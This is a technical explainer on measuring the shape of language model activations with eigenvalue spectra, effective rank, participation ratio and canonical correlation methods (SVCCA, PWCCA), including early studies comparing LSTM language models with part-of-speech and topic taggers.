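# Spectral analysis of language model activations: principal components, canonical correlation and layer-wise structure

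## Activations, covariance matrices and eigenvalues

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The network represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, and each layer revises that vector. A single activation is hard to interpret. But activations from thousands of tokens form a cloud of points in a space with one dimension for each entry in the vector, and researchers can measure the cloud's shape. It may be nearly round, or stretched along a few directions and almost flat in the rest.

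Spectral analysis measures this shape by finding the directions along which the cloud varies most, called principal components, and the variance along each. The spectrum is the list of these variances from largest to smallest. Researchers use spectra to compare the layers of one model, different models, or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). A related method, canonical correlation analysis, finds matching directions in two clouds. Researchers began using it on network layers in 2017.

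### One vector per token per layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, and each block has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately, through a wider hidden layer. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in:

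$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is a token's vector before block $l$, $a_l$ is the output of attention and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and every output added so far. Its width $d$ ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 32 blocks gives 33 vectors for each token, one from the embedding and one after each block.

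Each block adds its output to the running vector, which makes the activations of neighbouring layers similar even before training. If a block adds a vector that is orthogonal to the running one and a third as long, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still about 0.95. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer actively removes it, though they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. High similarity between layers 10 and 11 is therefore expected by default, and it is weak evidence that the two layers have the same function.

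The additive structure also means that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In principle, then, no individual coordinate of the stream is special. A spectrum is well suited to describing the stream because rotating the activations does not change the variances along their principal components, or anything computed from those variances.

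### From vectors to a spectrum

Take $N$ tokens and stack their vectors from one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Subtract from each column its mean over the tokens, so that the cloud sits around the origin, and call the result $X_c$. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N} X_c^{\top} X_c$$

It has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ tells how dimensions $j$ and $k$ vary together over the tokens, and the diagonal holds the variance of each dimension by itself. (Some researchers divide by $N-1$ instead. With thousands of tokens the difference is negligible, and it cancels once the eigenvalues become shares of a total.)

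An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only scales, so that $Cv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $v$ has length one, the variance of the activations along $v$ is $v^{\top} C v = \lambda$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and each of the remaining $d - 1$, in decreasing order of eigenvalue, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance.

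For example, suppose two dimensions each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are then 3 and 1. The first principal component runs along the diagonal, where both dimensions rise together, a pattern that can't be seen by looking at either dimension alone. This component holds three quarters of the total variance.

In practice programs often skip the covariance matrix and compute the singular value decomposition of the centred data, $X_c = U S V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue follows from a singular value by

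$$\lambda_i = \frac{s_i^2}{N}$$

The eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, which makes them much less even. The same formula therefore gives different results when applied to singular values and to eigenvalues.

### Summarising the spectrum

A model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 eigenvalues per layer, and most studies boil them down to one or two numbers. The usual first step is to divide each eigenvalue by the total, which gives the share of variance that each component explains:

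$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Adding up the shares from the largest down gives the cumulative explained variance, which can be used to count the components needed to reach a threshold such as 95%. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) did this for small transformers, 120 dimensions wide, trained on artificial sequences generated by five hidden processes. Tracking the processes separately should take 10 dimensions in total, while tracking all their joint states should take 135 to reach the same 95%. The network needed about 100 components before training and 11 after. Such a count is easy to read, but the threshold is arbitrary and changing it can change the count a lot.

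Effective rank avoids the threshold. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction with any variance at all, so two strongly correlated variables have rank two even when nearly everything happens along one line. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version that takes fractional values. They treated the shares as a probability distribution, computed its entropy and took the exponential:

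$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The result lies between 1, when one direction holds everything, and the ordinary rank, when all the nonzero shares are equal.

The participation ratio has the same two extremes but a simpler formula:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If a layer's variance falls into four shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.94, and its exponential gives an effective rank of about 2.56. The squared shares add up to 0.52, whose reciprocal gives a participation ratio of about 1.92. The two results differ because the formulas weight the small shares differently. Squaring shrinks 0.1 to 0.01, so the large share supplies 94% of the sum of squares, while the three small shares together supply almost three quarters of the entropy. *Connectivity structure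 and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that, by Jensen's inequality, the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) warns that the two can differ greatly when there is a long tail of small eigenvalues. In the last row below, the dominant share is still 0.7, but the remaining 0.3 is spread over 300 directions.

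| Shares of variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One of 0.7, three of 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 4 |
| One of 0.7, 300 of 0.001 | 10.2 | 2.04 | 251 |

All three columns are correct. A researcher who cares about the few directions that dominate distances between activations will want the participation ratio, while one who suspects that the tail holds something useful will prefer the effective rank. Values of these two measures cannot be compared with each other.

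That mistake is easy to make because papers use the names inconsistently. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), for instance, uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio. The entropy formula also has two versions. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) brought effective rank into the study of learned representations, under the name RankMe, for image networks that learn without labels. It normalised the singular values of the data matrix. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) kept the name but normalised the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. When the eigenvalue shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the eigenvalue version gives about 2.56 and the singular-value version about 3.58 for the same data. From here on, effective rank means the eigenvalue version.

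The decay exponent describes the slope of the spectrum instead of counting directions. In many models the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

On a log-log plot this is a straight line, and $\alpha$ is its downward slope. With a larger exponent, fewer directions hold most of the variance. For an exact power law over 1,000 dimensions, an exponent of 1 puts 13% of the variance in the first component and gives a participation ratio of about 34. With an exponent of 2, the first component holds 61% and the participation ratio drops to 2.5. Li and colleagues value the exponent partly because, unlike effective rank, it does not grow with the width of the model. Using it assumes that the spectrum follows a power law over the ranks in the fit.

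### What a finite sample does to the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues described so far are exact properties of the cloud of activations. In an experiment, they are estimated from a sample of tokens, which introduces systematic errors.

Pure noise shows this best. Let every dimension be independent of the others with variance 1, so that every true eigenvalue is 1 and the true spectrum is flat. Draw $N$ vectors and compute the covariance matrix. Principal component analysis looks for the direction of greatest variance in this particular sample, and with $d$ dimensions to search it will find one where the sample happens to spread more than it should. At the other end it finds directions where the sample happens to spread too little. The Marchenko-Pastur law, a result from the theory of large random matrices, gives the outcome when $N$ and $d$ are both large. With $\gamma = d/N$ no greater than 1,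 the eigenvalues fill the interval between

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma}\right)^2$$

with density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda}$$

With four tokens per dimension, $N = 4d$, the square root of $\gamma$ is one half and the eigenvalues run from about 0.25 to about 2.25. The largest is nine times the smallest, although the true variance is the same in every direction. The participation ratio is $0.8d$ and the effective rank is about $0.88d$, when both should be $d$. A decay exponent fitted to this spectrum would be positive. Even with 100 tokens per dimension, the eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21.

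Similar ratios occur in practice. Li and colleagues computed their main pretraining results from 15,000 sequences, with one vector from each, which gives 3.7 vectors per dimension for a model 4,096 dimensions wide. Real activations are far from noise, and their leading eigenvalues usually stand well clear of the Marchenko-Pastur range, so estimates of the top of the spectrum are much more reliable than this example suggests. The eigenvalues in the tail lack this separation, so their estimates are less reliable. Tokens from the same passage also resemble one another, so 15,000 tokens from a few documents hold less information than 15,000 from separate ones.

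Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out how the error affects the participation ratio. With $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons, the value from the sample follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

So the smallest of the three quantities usually has the most effect on the result. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and a true participation ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of about 81 with 483 sentences and about 32 with 48. The derivation assumes large numbers throughout, and that the rows of the matrix have roughly equal lengths, as do the columns. Language models do not always satisfy these assumptions.

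The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of four matrix entries, and the bias comes from terms in which the same input or the same neuron appears more often than it should. Leaving those terms out gives unbiased estimates of both parts, with only a small error left from the division. In a test on a Llama 3 model, using the last token of sentences in nine languages, the uncorrected formula gave values far too low at a tenth of the sample, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant as the sample grew. The uncorrected curve kept its overall shape from layer to layer, which gives some support to studies that report only trends, provided they use the same number of tokens throughout.

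### Choices that change a spectrum

Sample size is one of several decisions behind every published spectrum, and papers do not always spell them out.

The first choice is which tokens to include. Li and colleagues keep only the last token of each sequence, because its final vector determines the model's next prediction and draws on the whole context. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) uses every token position, which can produce a very different cloud of activations. Sampling all positions includes the first token, which often has massive activations, meaning values in a few fixed dimensions that are far larger than the rest. It also mixes tokens that have almost no context with tokens that have a great deal. The choice of text matters too, since computer code and news may produce clouds with different shapes. Li and colleagues found the same pattern of changes over training when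 they repeated their measurements with other sample sizes, sequence lengths and datasets, but this does not mean that absolute values can be compared across those settings.

The choice of layer can also matter. Li and colleagues found the same phases of training at every depth they examined and judged the last layer sufficient. In the 36-layer models that Liu and colleagues studied, the link between an early spectrum and the later efficiency of training was strongest in the deepest layer they recorded, and it was weak or had an inconsistent sign in early and middle layers. The two results concern different questions, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that a layer suitable for one purpose may not suit another.

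"The activation at layer 20" can mean the vector before or after normalisation. Transformers normalise the vector before each attention or feed-forward layer uses it, which brings the vectors of all tokens to a similar scale. This removes most of the extra weight that tokens with long vectors have in the covariance matrix. Each token is scaled by a different factor, so no single rescaling converts the spectrum before normalisation into the one after it. A study that measured the last layer after the model's final normalisation but all earlier layers before normalisation would find a jump at the end caused by this inconsistency rather than by learning.

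Centring can matter most of all. Without it, the matrix in the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{N} X^{\top} X = C + \bar{x}\bar{x}^{\top}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. If the squared length of the mean is nine times the total variance, the first component of the uncentred spectrum holds at least 90% of the total and points almost exactly along the mean. The participation ratio can then be no higher than about 1.23, however rich the variation around the mean may be. The effective rank still registers the tail, but only faintly: if the variation around the mean is spread evenly over 4,000 directions, the uncentred spectrum gives about 3.2 and the centred one 4,000. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which applies these measures to embeddings of text, reports smaller differences between conditions without centring for just this reason. Chun and colleagues add that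 centring each neuron over the inputs and centring each input over the neurons generally yield different dimensionalities. The first is the usual choice and the one in the formulas above.

Estimating the decay exponent also requires choosing a range of ranks to fit, because real spectra curve on logarithmic axes. For example, if eigenvalues fall as $1/(i+10)$, the decay exponent is 0.5 near rank 10 and 0.91 near rank 100. An exponent reported without its range is therefore close to meaningless, which is why Liu and colleagues fix their ranges in advance.

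### Spectra of activations and spectra of weights

A separate line of research studies the spectra of a model's weight matrices, which contain the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when the model runs. It uses similar tools. For example, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the participation ratio to both hidden activations and weights. Unlike a weight spectrum, an activation spectrum depends on the input text as well as the weights.

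If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the covariance of its output is

$$C_{\text{out}} = W C_{\text{in}} W^{\top}$$

When the weight matrix $W$ is a rotation, all its singular values equal 1, so its spectrum is flat, but the output activations have the same covariance spectrum as the input. Activations can therefore occupy only a few directions even when the weight spectrum is flat.

In trained models, the singular vectors of the weight matrices are still related to the principal components of the activations. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes them well at random initialisation. After training, many matrices had singular values outside the predicted range. They then checked whether the corresponding singular vectors lined up with principal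 components of the activations entering the layer. In one BERT matrix, the best match exceeded a cosine of 0.5, whereas chance would give little more than 0.1 in 768 dimensions. The overlap was considerably lower for singular values inside the predicted range. In Pythia and Llama, the matrices that carry the output of attention back into the residual stream had spectra within the random range and showed no notable overlap with the activations.

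## Canonical correlation applied to network layers, 2017-2018

A spectrum describes only one set of activations. Comparing two sets is harder because the neurons of different networks do not correspond. A neuron here means one entry of a layer's activation vector, and so one column of the matrix $X$. If a researcher trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, neuron 17 in the first copy has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the second. Even within a single network, two layers may have different numbers of neurons.

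Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried three ways of matching neurons between networks: one to one, one to several, and group to group. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) later found that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons had a counterpart in a second network, even in the layers closest to the input or output.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of neurons instead. Hotelling developed the method in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936) for problems such as relating people's scores on mental tests to their physical measurements. He wanted only those relations that stay the same under any linear remixing of the variables within either set. For instance, the result should be the same whether a researcher records shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to top of head, or shoulder height and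 total height.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) say in *SVCCA* that they were the first to compare the layers of deep networks this way. Their experiments and the follow-up work of 2018 used image classifiers and small recurrent networks, not transformers. The results show where the methods and many of the later questions came from, but they are not evidence about current language models.

### Deriving the canonical correlations

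Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers for the same $N$ inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. Choose a vector of weights $a$, one for each neuron in the first layer. Then $Xa$ is a list of $N$ numbers, one weighted sum per input. A second vector $b$ does the same for $Y$. CCA looks for the weights that make the two lists correlate as strongly as possible, so it maximises

$$\rho = \frac{a^{\top} \Sigma_{XY}\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top} \Sigma_{XX}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top} \Sigma_{YY}\, b}}$$

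Here $\Sigma_{XX} = X^{\top}X/N$ is the covariance matrix of the first layer and $\Sigma_{YY}$ is that of the second. The cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XY} = X^{\top}Y/N$ measures how each neuron in one layer varies with each neuron in the other.

The denominator makes this expression awkward to maximise directly, but a change of basis simplifies it. Write

$$a = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\, u, \qquad b = \Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}\, v$$

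The matrix $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma_{XX}$, but each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Applying it to the activations stretches the narrow directions of the cloud and shrinks the wide ones until the variance is 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening. In the new basis $a^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}\,a$ is simply $u^{\top}u$, and the correlation becomes

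$$\rho = \frac{u^{\top} M v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}, \qquad M = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_{XY}\, \Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$$

The last step is a singular value decomposition of this whitened cross-covariance, $M = U \Lambda V^{\top}$. The largest singular value is the highest correlation that any pair of weighted sums can reach, and the first columns of $U$ and $V$, converted back to the original basis, give the weights. Each later singular value is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier pairs. These singular values are the canonical correlations, and each lies between 0 and 1. There are as many of them as there are neurons in the smaller layer.

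For example, suppose the first layer has two uncorrelated neurons $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, and the second layer has the neurons $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. No neuron in one layer has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. The whitened cross-covariance is

$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values are 1, so CCA gives two perfect correlations. This is correct because each layer is a linear function of the other.

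The same thing happens whenever one layer is an invertible linear transformation of the other. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) consider this property well suited to neural networks, because a layer's activations typically go through a linear transformation before the network uses them again. For instance, rotating a residual stream would leave every canonical correlation unchanged.

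The drawback of this invariance is that whitening flattens the spectrum, so a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the first principal component. Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate accurately from a finite sample. Later critics argued that a similarity score should not ignore so much information about variance, and both of the methods that researchers built on CCA in 2017 and 2018 restored some of it.

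Sample size matters even more for CCA than for a spectrum, because CCA searches two layers at once for combinations that happen to correlate. Over $N$ tokens, each weighted sum of a layer's activations is a list of $N$ numbers, and together these lists form a subspace of $N$-dimensional space. If the dimensions of two layers' subspaces add up to more than $N$, the subspaces must overlap, and every shared direction has a correlation of exactly 1. Two layers with 4,096 dimensions each would therefore show some perfect correlations on fewer than 8,192 tokens, even if their activations were pure noise.

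More data reduces spurious correlation only gradually. *Introduction*, the tutorial notebook that accompanies the SVCCA code, compares random numbers for two sets of imaginary neurons, one of 100 and one of 50. With 2,000 inputs, the mean canonical correlation is 0.21, although the true value is zero. The notebook recommends using five to ten times as many inputs as neurons, which would mean roughly 20,000 to 41,000 tokens for a layer 4,096 wide. It also recommends comparing every result with a random baseline.

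### SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, is the method that Raghu and colleagues proposed. It has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each layer's centred activations and keep the leading components that together hold 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced layers.
3. Average the canonical correlations to get a single similarity score.

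With $c$ canonical correlations left after the reduction, the score is

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \rho_i$$

Raghu and colleagues use an example to explain the first step, which discards each layer's small components. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations between A and each of the other layers, although A captures all the useful information in B and only part of it in C. Discarding the small components removes the noise from B and keeps all 200 dimensions of C. This works only if noise has low variance and useful information does not.

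The main text describes the 99% threshold as a share of variance, but the formula in the appendix sums singular values without squaring them. As with effective rank, this changes the result. If a layer has one singular value of 100 and ten of 3, the first component accounts for 99.1% of the variance, so the variance rule would keep only that component. But it makes up only 77% of the sum of the singular values, so the appendix formula would keep all eleven.

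In a first demonstration, Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same regression task from different starting weights. The networks' most active neurons behaved quite differently, but their leading SVCCA directions were nearly identical apart from sign. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) shows the same contrast in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The directions shared by these classifiers also lined up with the classes. For example, one pair gave negative values for images of a single class.

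Raghu and colleagues next tested how many directions a network needs. They trained two convolutional networks (a common design for images) on CIFAR-10 and used SVCCA to rank the directions that a given layer shared across the two. They then projected the layer's output onto the top few directions and measured accuracy without retraining. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Matching that accuracy by keeping individual neurons, either random ones or the most active ones, required far more dimensions. The important directions were also spread over many neurons, since even 100 well-chosen neurons could not preserve the accuracy of the top 20 directions.

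This is good evidence that the layer used a small part of its space. It is weaker evidence for SVCCA, because principal components might have done just as well. A NeurIPS peer reviewer of *SVCCA* (2017) asked why the experiment needed two networks and CCA instead of principal component analysis on one network, and requested that comparison. The paper's main experiment uses only sets of neurons as baselines.

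Raghu and colleagues also used the result to compress networks. A layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ can instead project $x$ onto $k$ directions with a matrix $P$, replacing $Wx$ with $(WP^{\top})(Px)$. The matrix $WP^{\top}$ is smaller than $W$ and can be computed in advance. The researchers compressed the last five layers of a network to 0.35 of their original size with hardly any loss of accuracy. Directions chosen by comparing each layer with the network's own output worked better than those chosen by comparing it with a second network.

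Canonical correlation can also compare a full layer with part of another. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many classes, Raghu and colleagues compared each layer with the output for a single class. Similarity to the "fire truck" output rose at an earlier layer than similarity to the outputs for four dog breeds. The curves for the two husky-like breeds were almost the same, as were those for the two terriers. Layers in such networks have a neuron for every image position and channel, so the covariance matrices are very large. A Fourier transform of each channel splits them into small blocks, which makes the calculation feasible.

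### Layers that settle from the input upwards

Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA to study how layers change during training. They saved checkpoints of a convolutional network and a residual network while training them on CIFAR-10, and compared every layer at each checkpoint with every layer of the fully trained network. Layers near the input reached their final form first, and deeper layers followed. They called this pattern bottom-up convergence and noted that the very top layers were an exception.

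The plots also reflected the networks' design. Layers that only rescale their input were almost identical to the layers before them, as expected from a score that ignores scale. The residual network, which has a residual stream like a transformer's, showed a striped pattern of high similarity to earlier layers.

If early layers finish learning early, there is little reason to keep training them. Raghu and colleagues tested this with Freeze Training, which fixes the layers one after another from the input upwards. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop changing after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on. Frozen layers no longer need gradients. If every layer needs the same amount of computation, this schedule skips a little under half of the gradient computation, although each input still has to pass through the whole network. Over ten runs, the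 method also appeared to improve accuracy on new images. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code repository for the two papers, describes the supporting experiments as preliminary and lists other architectures and learning rates as open questions.

A NeurIPS reviewer questioned whether bottom-up convergence was a general effect or a consequence of using convolutional networks, whose early layers have fewer parameters. The same reviewer noticed that some layers' similarity to their final state stayed fairly low until the very end of training and then jumped to 1, and suspected noise in the training of the top layers. The similarity must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where each layer is compared with itself. A layer that random updates keep changing will therefore look unfinished until training stops, even if it learned everything useful long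 before.

*Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) later applied a different method to image networks and also found that shallow layers settled earlier. But the learning rate (the size of each update) dropped every 30 passes through the data, and the layers' representations jumped at each drop. The jumps were larger in deeper layers, so the timing of convergence depends partly on the training schedule.

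The cause is also uncertain. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that the proposed explanations partly contradict one another. Shallow layers may stop changing because they have reached their best state or because their gradients have become too small to change them. The first explanation would justify freezing a layer, while the second would mean that the layer stopped too soon. The SVCCA paper itself first tested the claim on a language model in 2017, using a small recurrent network.

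### Weighting the correlations

SVCCA's average gives equal weight to every direction that passes the 99% threshold. Morcos and colleagues suspected that many of these directions did not matter. They compared layers during training with their final versions and found that many canonical correlations were still rising long after the network's performance had levelled off.

Morcos and colleagues then separated the directions that settled early from those that did not. They ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through, and took the 100 most correlated directions and the 100 least correlated. They compared each group with the layer at other points in training. The top 100 remained stable throughout, while the bottom 100 soon lost almost all correlation with the layer. The pattern was the same in image networks and in recurrent networks trained on text. They concluded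 that the stable directions carry the signal and the unstable ones are probably noise, because a direction that is still changing when performance has levelled off is unlikely to be essential to the task.

Their remedy, projection weighted CCA or PWCCA, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Let $h_i = Xa_i$ be the weighted sum for the $i$-th canonical correlation, scaled to length one, and let $z_j$ be the values of neuron $j$ over all the inputs, which is column $j$ of $X$. The weights are

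$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, z_j \rangle\right|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde{\alpha}_i}{\sum_k \tilde{\alpha}_k}$$

and the score and the corresponding distance are

$$\text{PWCCA} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \text{distance} = 1 - \text{PWCCA}$$

A direction gets a large weight if many neurons in the first layer vary along it. The sum uses absolute values instead of squares, so the weights are not exact shares of variance, but they serve much the same purpose.

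Suppose two layers have canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.2. Their plain average is 0.55, but PWCCA with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.76. The weights come from the first layer only, so swapping the layers can change the result. If the second layer spread its activity evenly over the two directions, the swapped comparison would give 0.55.

Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on synthetic data with a known answer. They created 200 artificial neurons with values for 2,000 inputs, varying the number of signal dimensions from 20 to 199 and filling the rest with weaker noise. For the second network they rotated the signal and drew fresh noise, so the two networks shared only the signal. With 20 signal dimensions, only a tenth of the canonical correlations reflect shared signal, so their plain average would fall to 0.1 with unlimited data. As the share of signal fell, the plain average increasingly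 underestimated the similarity. PWCCA remained largely stable, and SVCCA did better than the plain average but worse than PWCCA.

The test somewhat favours PWCCA because it was designed with noise weaker than the signal. Morcos and colleagues defend this choice by noting that networks usually tolerate the removal of their smallest weights. The *Introduction* notebook, however, calls both SVCCA and PWCCA heuristics that may fail where low-variance directions matter.

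The notebook also shows how much the method of averaging can change a result. It compares the second hidden layers of two networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Each layer has 500 neurons. The plain average is 0.41, compared with 0.19 for random numbers. Keeping only 20 components per layer gives 0.73, compared with 0.04 for random numbers, and PWCCA gives 0.72, compared with 0.19 for random numbers.

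### Similarity between trained networks

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to test whether networks that learn the same task end up with similar layers. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another five with the same set of shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising the images.

The early layers were about as similar among the memorising networks as among the networks with correct labels, probably because any image network needs simple detectors for features such as edges. In later layers, the networks with correct labels resembled one another considerably more than the memorising networks did. Two memorising networks differed from each other about as much as a memorising network differed from one with correct labels. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) offers the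 intuition that there are more ways to memorise a dataset than to learn something that works on new images. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the same layers did not reveal the difference. The later layers still differed substantially among the networks with correct labels, so training on the same task did not lead to a single solution.

Wider networks were also more similar to one another after training. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter to seven times the standard size. The average CCA distance within a group fell from about 0.47 for narrow networks to 0.28 for wide ones. Before training, the distances were about 0.67 and 0.63, so most of the effect came from learning. Wider networks were also more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was -0.96.

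Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance between networks, computed on training data alone, might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set. The experiment does not establish this, because width varied across the groups and affected both distance and accuracy. The two could be strongly correlated even if distance did not predict accuracy among networks of equal width. In their next experiment, they trained 200 networks of identical design with various learning rates, and the networks fell into five clusters that matched the learning rates. Many networks in different clusters had similar test accuracy despite having quite different layers, which is a further reason for caution.

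### Recurrent networks trained on text

The language models in these papers were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a hidden state from each word to the next. Raghu and colleagues trained a multilayer LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and found that its lower layers settled before its upper ones. Morcos and colleagues found the same pattern using PWCCA on the Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2. They also found it using cosine and Euclidean distances, but with much more noise. In a deeper network, the result changed noticeably when they used the plain average of the correlations, so the finding depends partly on the choice of score.

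Morcos and colleagues also compared the hidden states at each position in 20-word blocks of text with those at the last position. Even under CCA, the states had little similarity until near the end of the block, which means that no linear transformation could turn the earlier states into the later ones. This was partly because the words kept changing. When the network received the same input repeatedly, starting early in the text, the states at all positions were highly similar under CCA. When the repetition started only after many different words, the distance between states rose markedly, so how the hidden state changed also depended on the network's earlier input.

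## First applications to language models, 2018-2020

The experiments on recurrent networks in 2017 and 2018 measured when layers stopped changing, but showed little about what they had learned. To find out when a language model learns grammar, researchers have to compare it with something whose content is known, such as a network trained to recognise nouns and verbs. They began making such comparisons in 2018 and soon extended them to transformers.

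### Comparing a language model with taggers

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) compared a language model with taggers, networks that assign each word to a category. They reasoned that if a language model represents part of speech, its layers should resemble those of a network trained only to predict part of speech.

The language model was a two-layer LSTM with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Saphra and Lopez trained it on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, they ran it on a test text and used SVCCA to compare its layers with those of the finished taggers.

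Each tagger was a smaller LSTM with one layer. The main taggers predicted the tag of the next word, because a language model's state after each word is used to predict the next word. The taggers used two sets of part-of-speech tags, one coarse and one fine, and two sets of semantic tags. Semantic tags mark differences in meaning that parts of speech miss, such as whether a comma stands for "and" or "or". For topic, each word's tag was the Wikipedia article it came from.

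| Tags | Classes | Accuracy on the next word's tag | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 51% | 14% |
| Semantic, coarse | 14 | 55% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | 50% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | 36% | 5% |

The accuracies are low because the tagger predicts each word's tag before receiving that word as input. Taggers that labelled the current word instead tagged part of speech with at least 93% accuracy, though topic accuracy hardly changed.

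A tagger's SVCCA similarity to a language model is informative only relative to an upper and a lower limit. The score can in theory reach 1, but two networks that learn the same task from different starting weights never match perfectly. Saphra and Lopez therefore estimated the upper limit by training a second language model that differed only in its initialisation. Its similarity to the first peaked near 0.64, and they did not expect any tagger to score higher. For the lower limit, they trained taggers on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These taggers still had some similarity to the language model, probably because the structure of the text shapes a network's layers even when the labels are meaningless.

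### Part of speech before topic

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger. Similarity was consistently lower for the semantic taggers and lowest for topic, where it also took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns part of speech early, because doing so quickly improves prediction, and continues to learn about topic later in training.

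The language model's similarity to the topic tagger rose over time but stayed below its similarity to the tagger with shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez infer that the model had discarded the context needed to identify a topic, which depends on vocabulary from the whole passage. They suggest that the similarity later rose because the model became better at remembering content words over longer distances. Another possibility is that the topic tagger had become unusually specialised, while the shuffled one remained more general. SVCCA can't distinguish between these explanations because a low score doesn't show which of the two networks is unusual.

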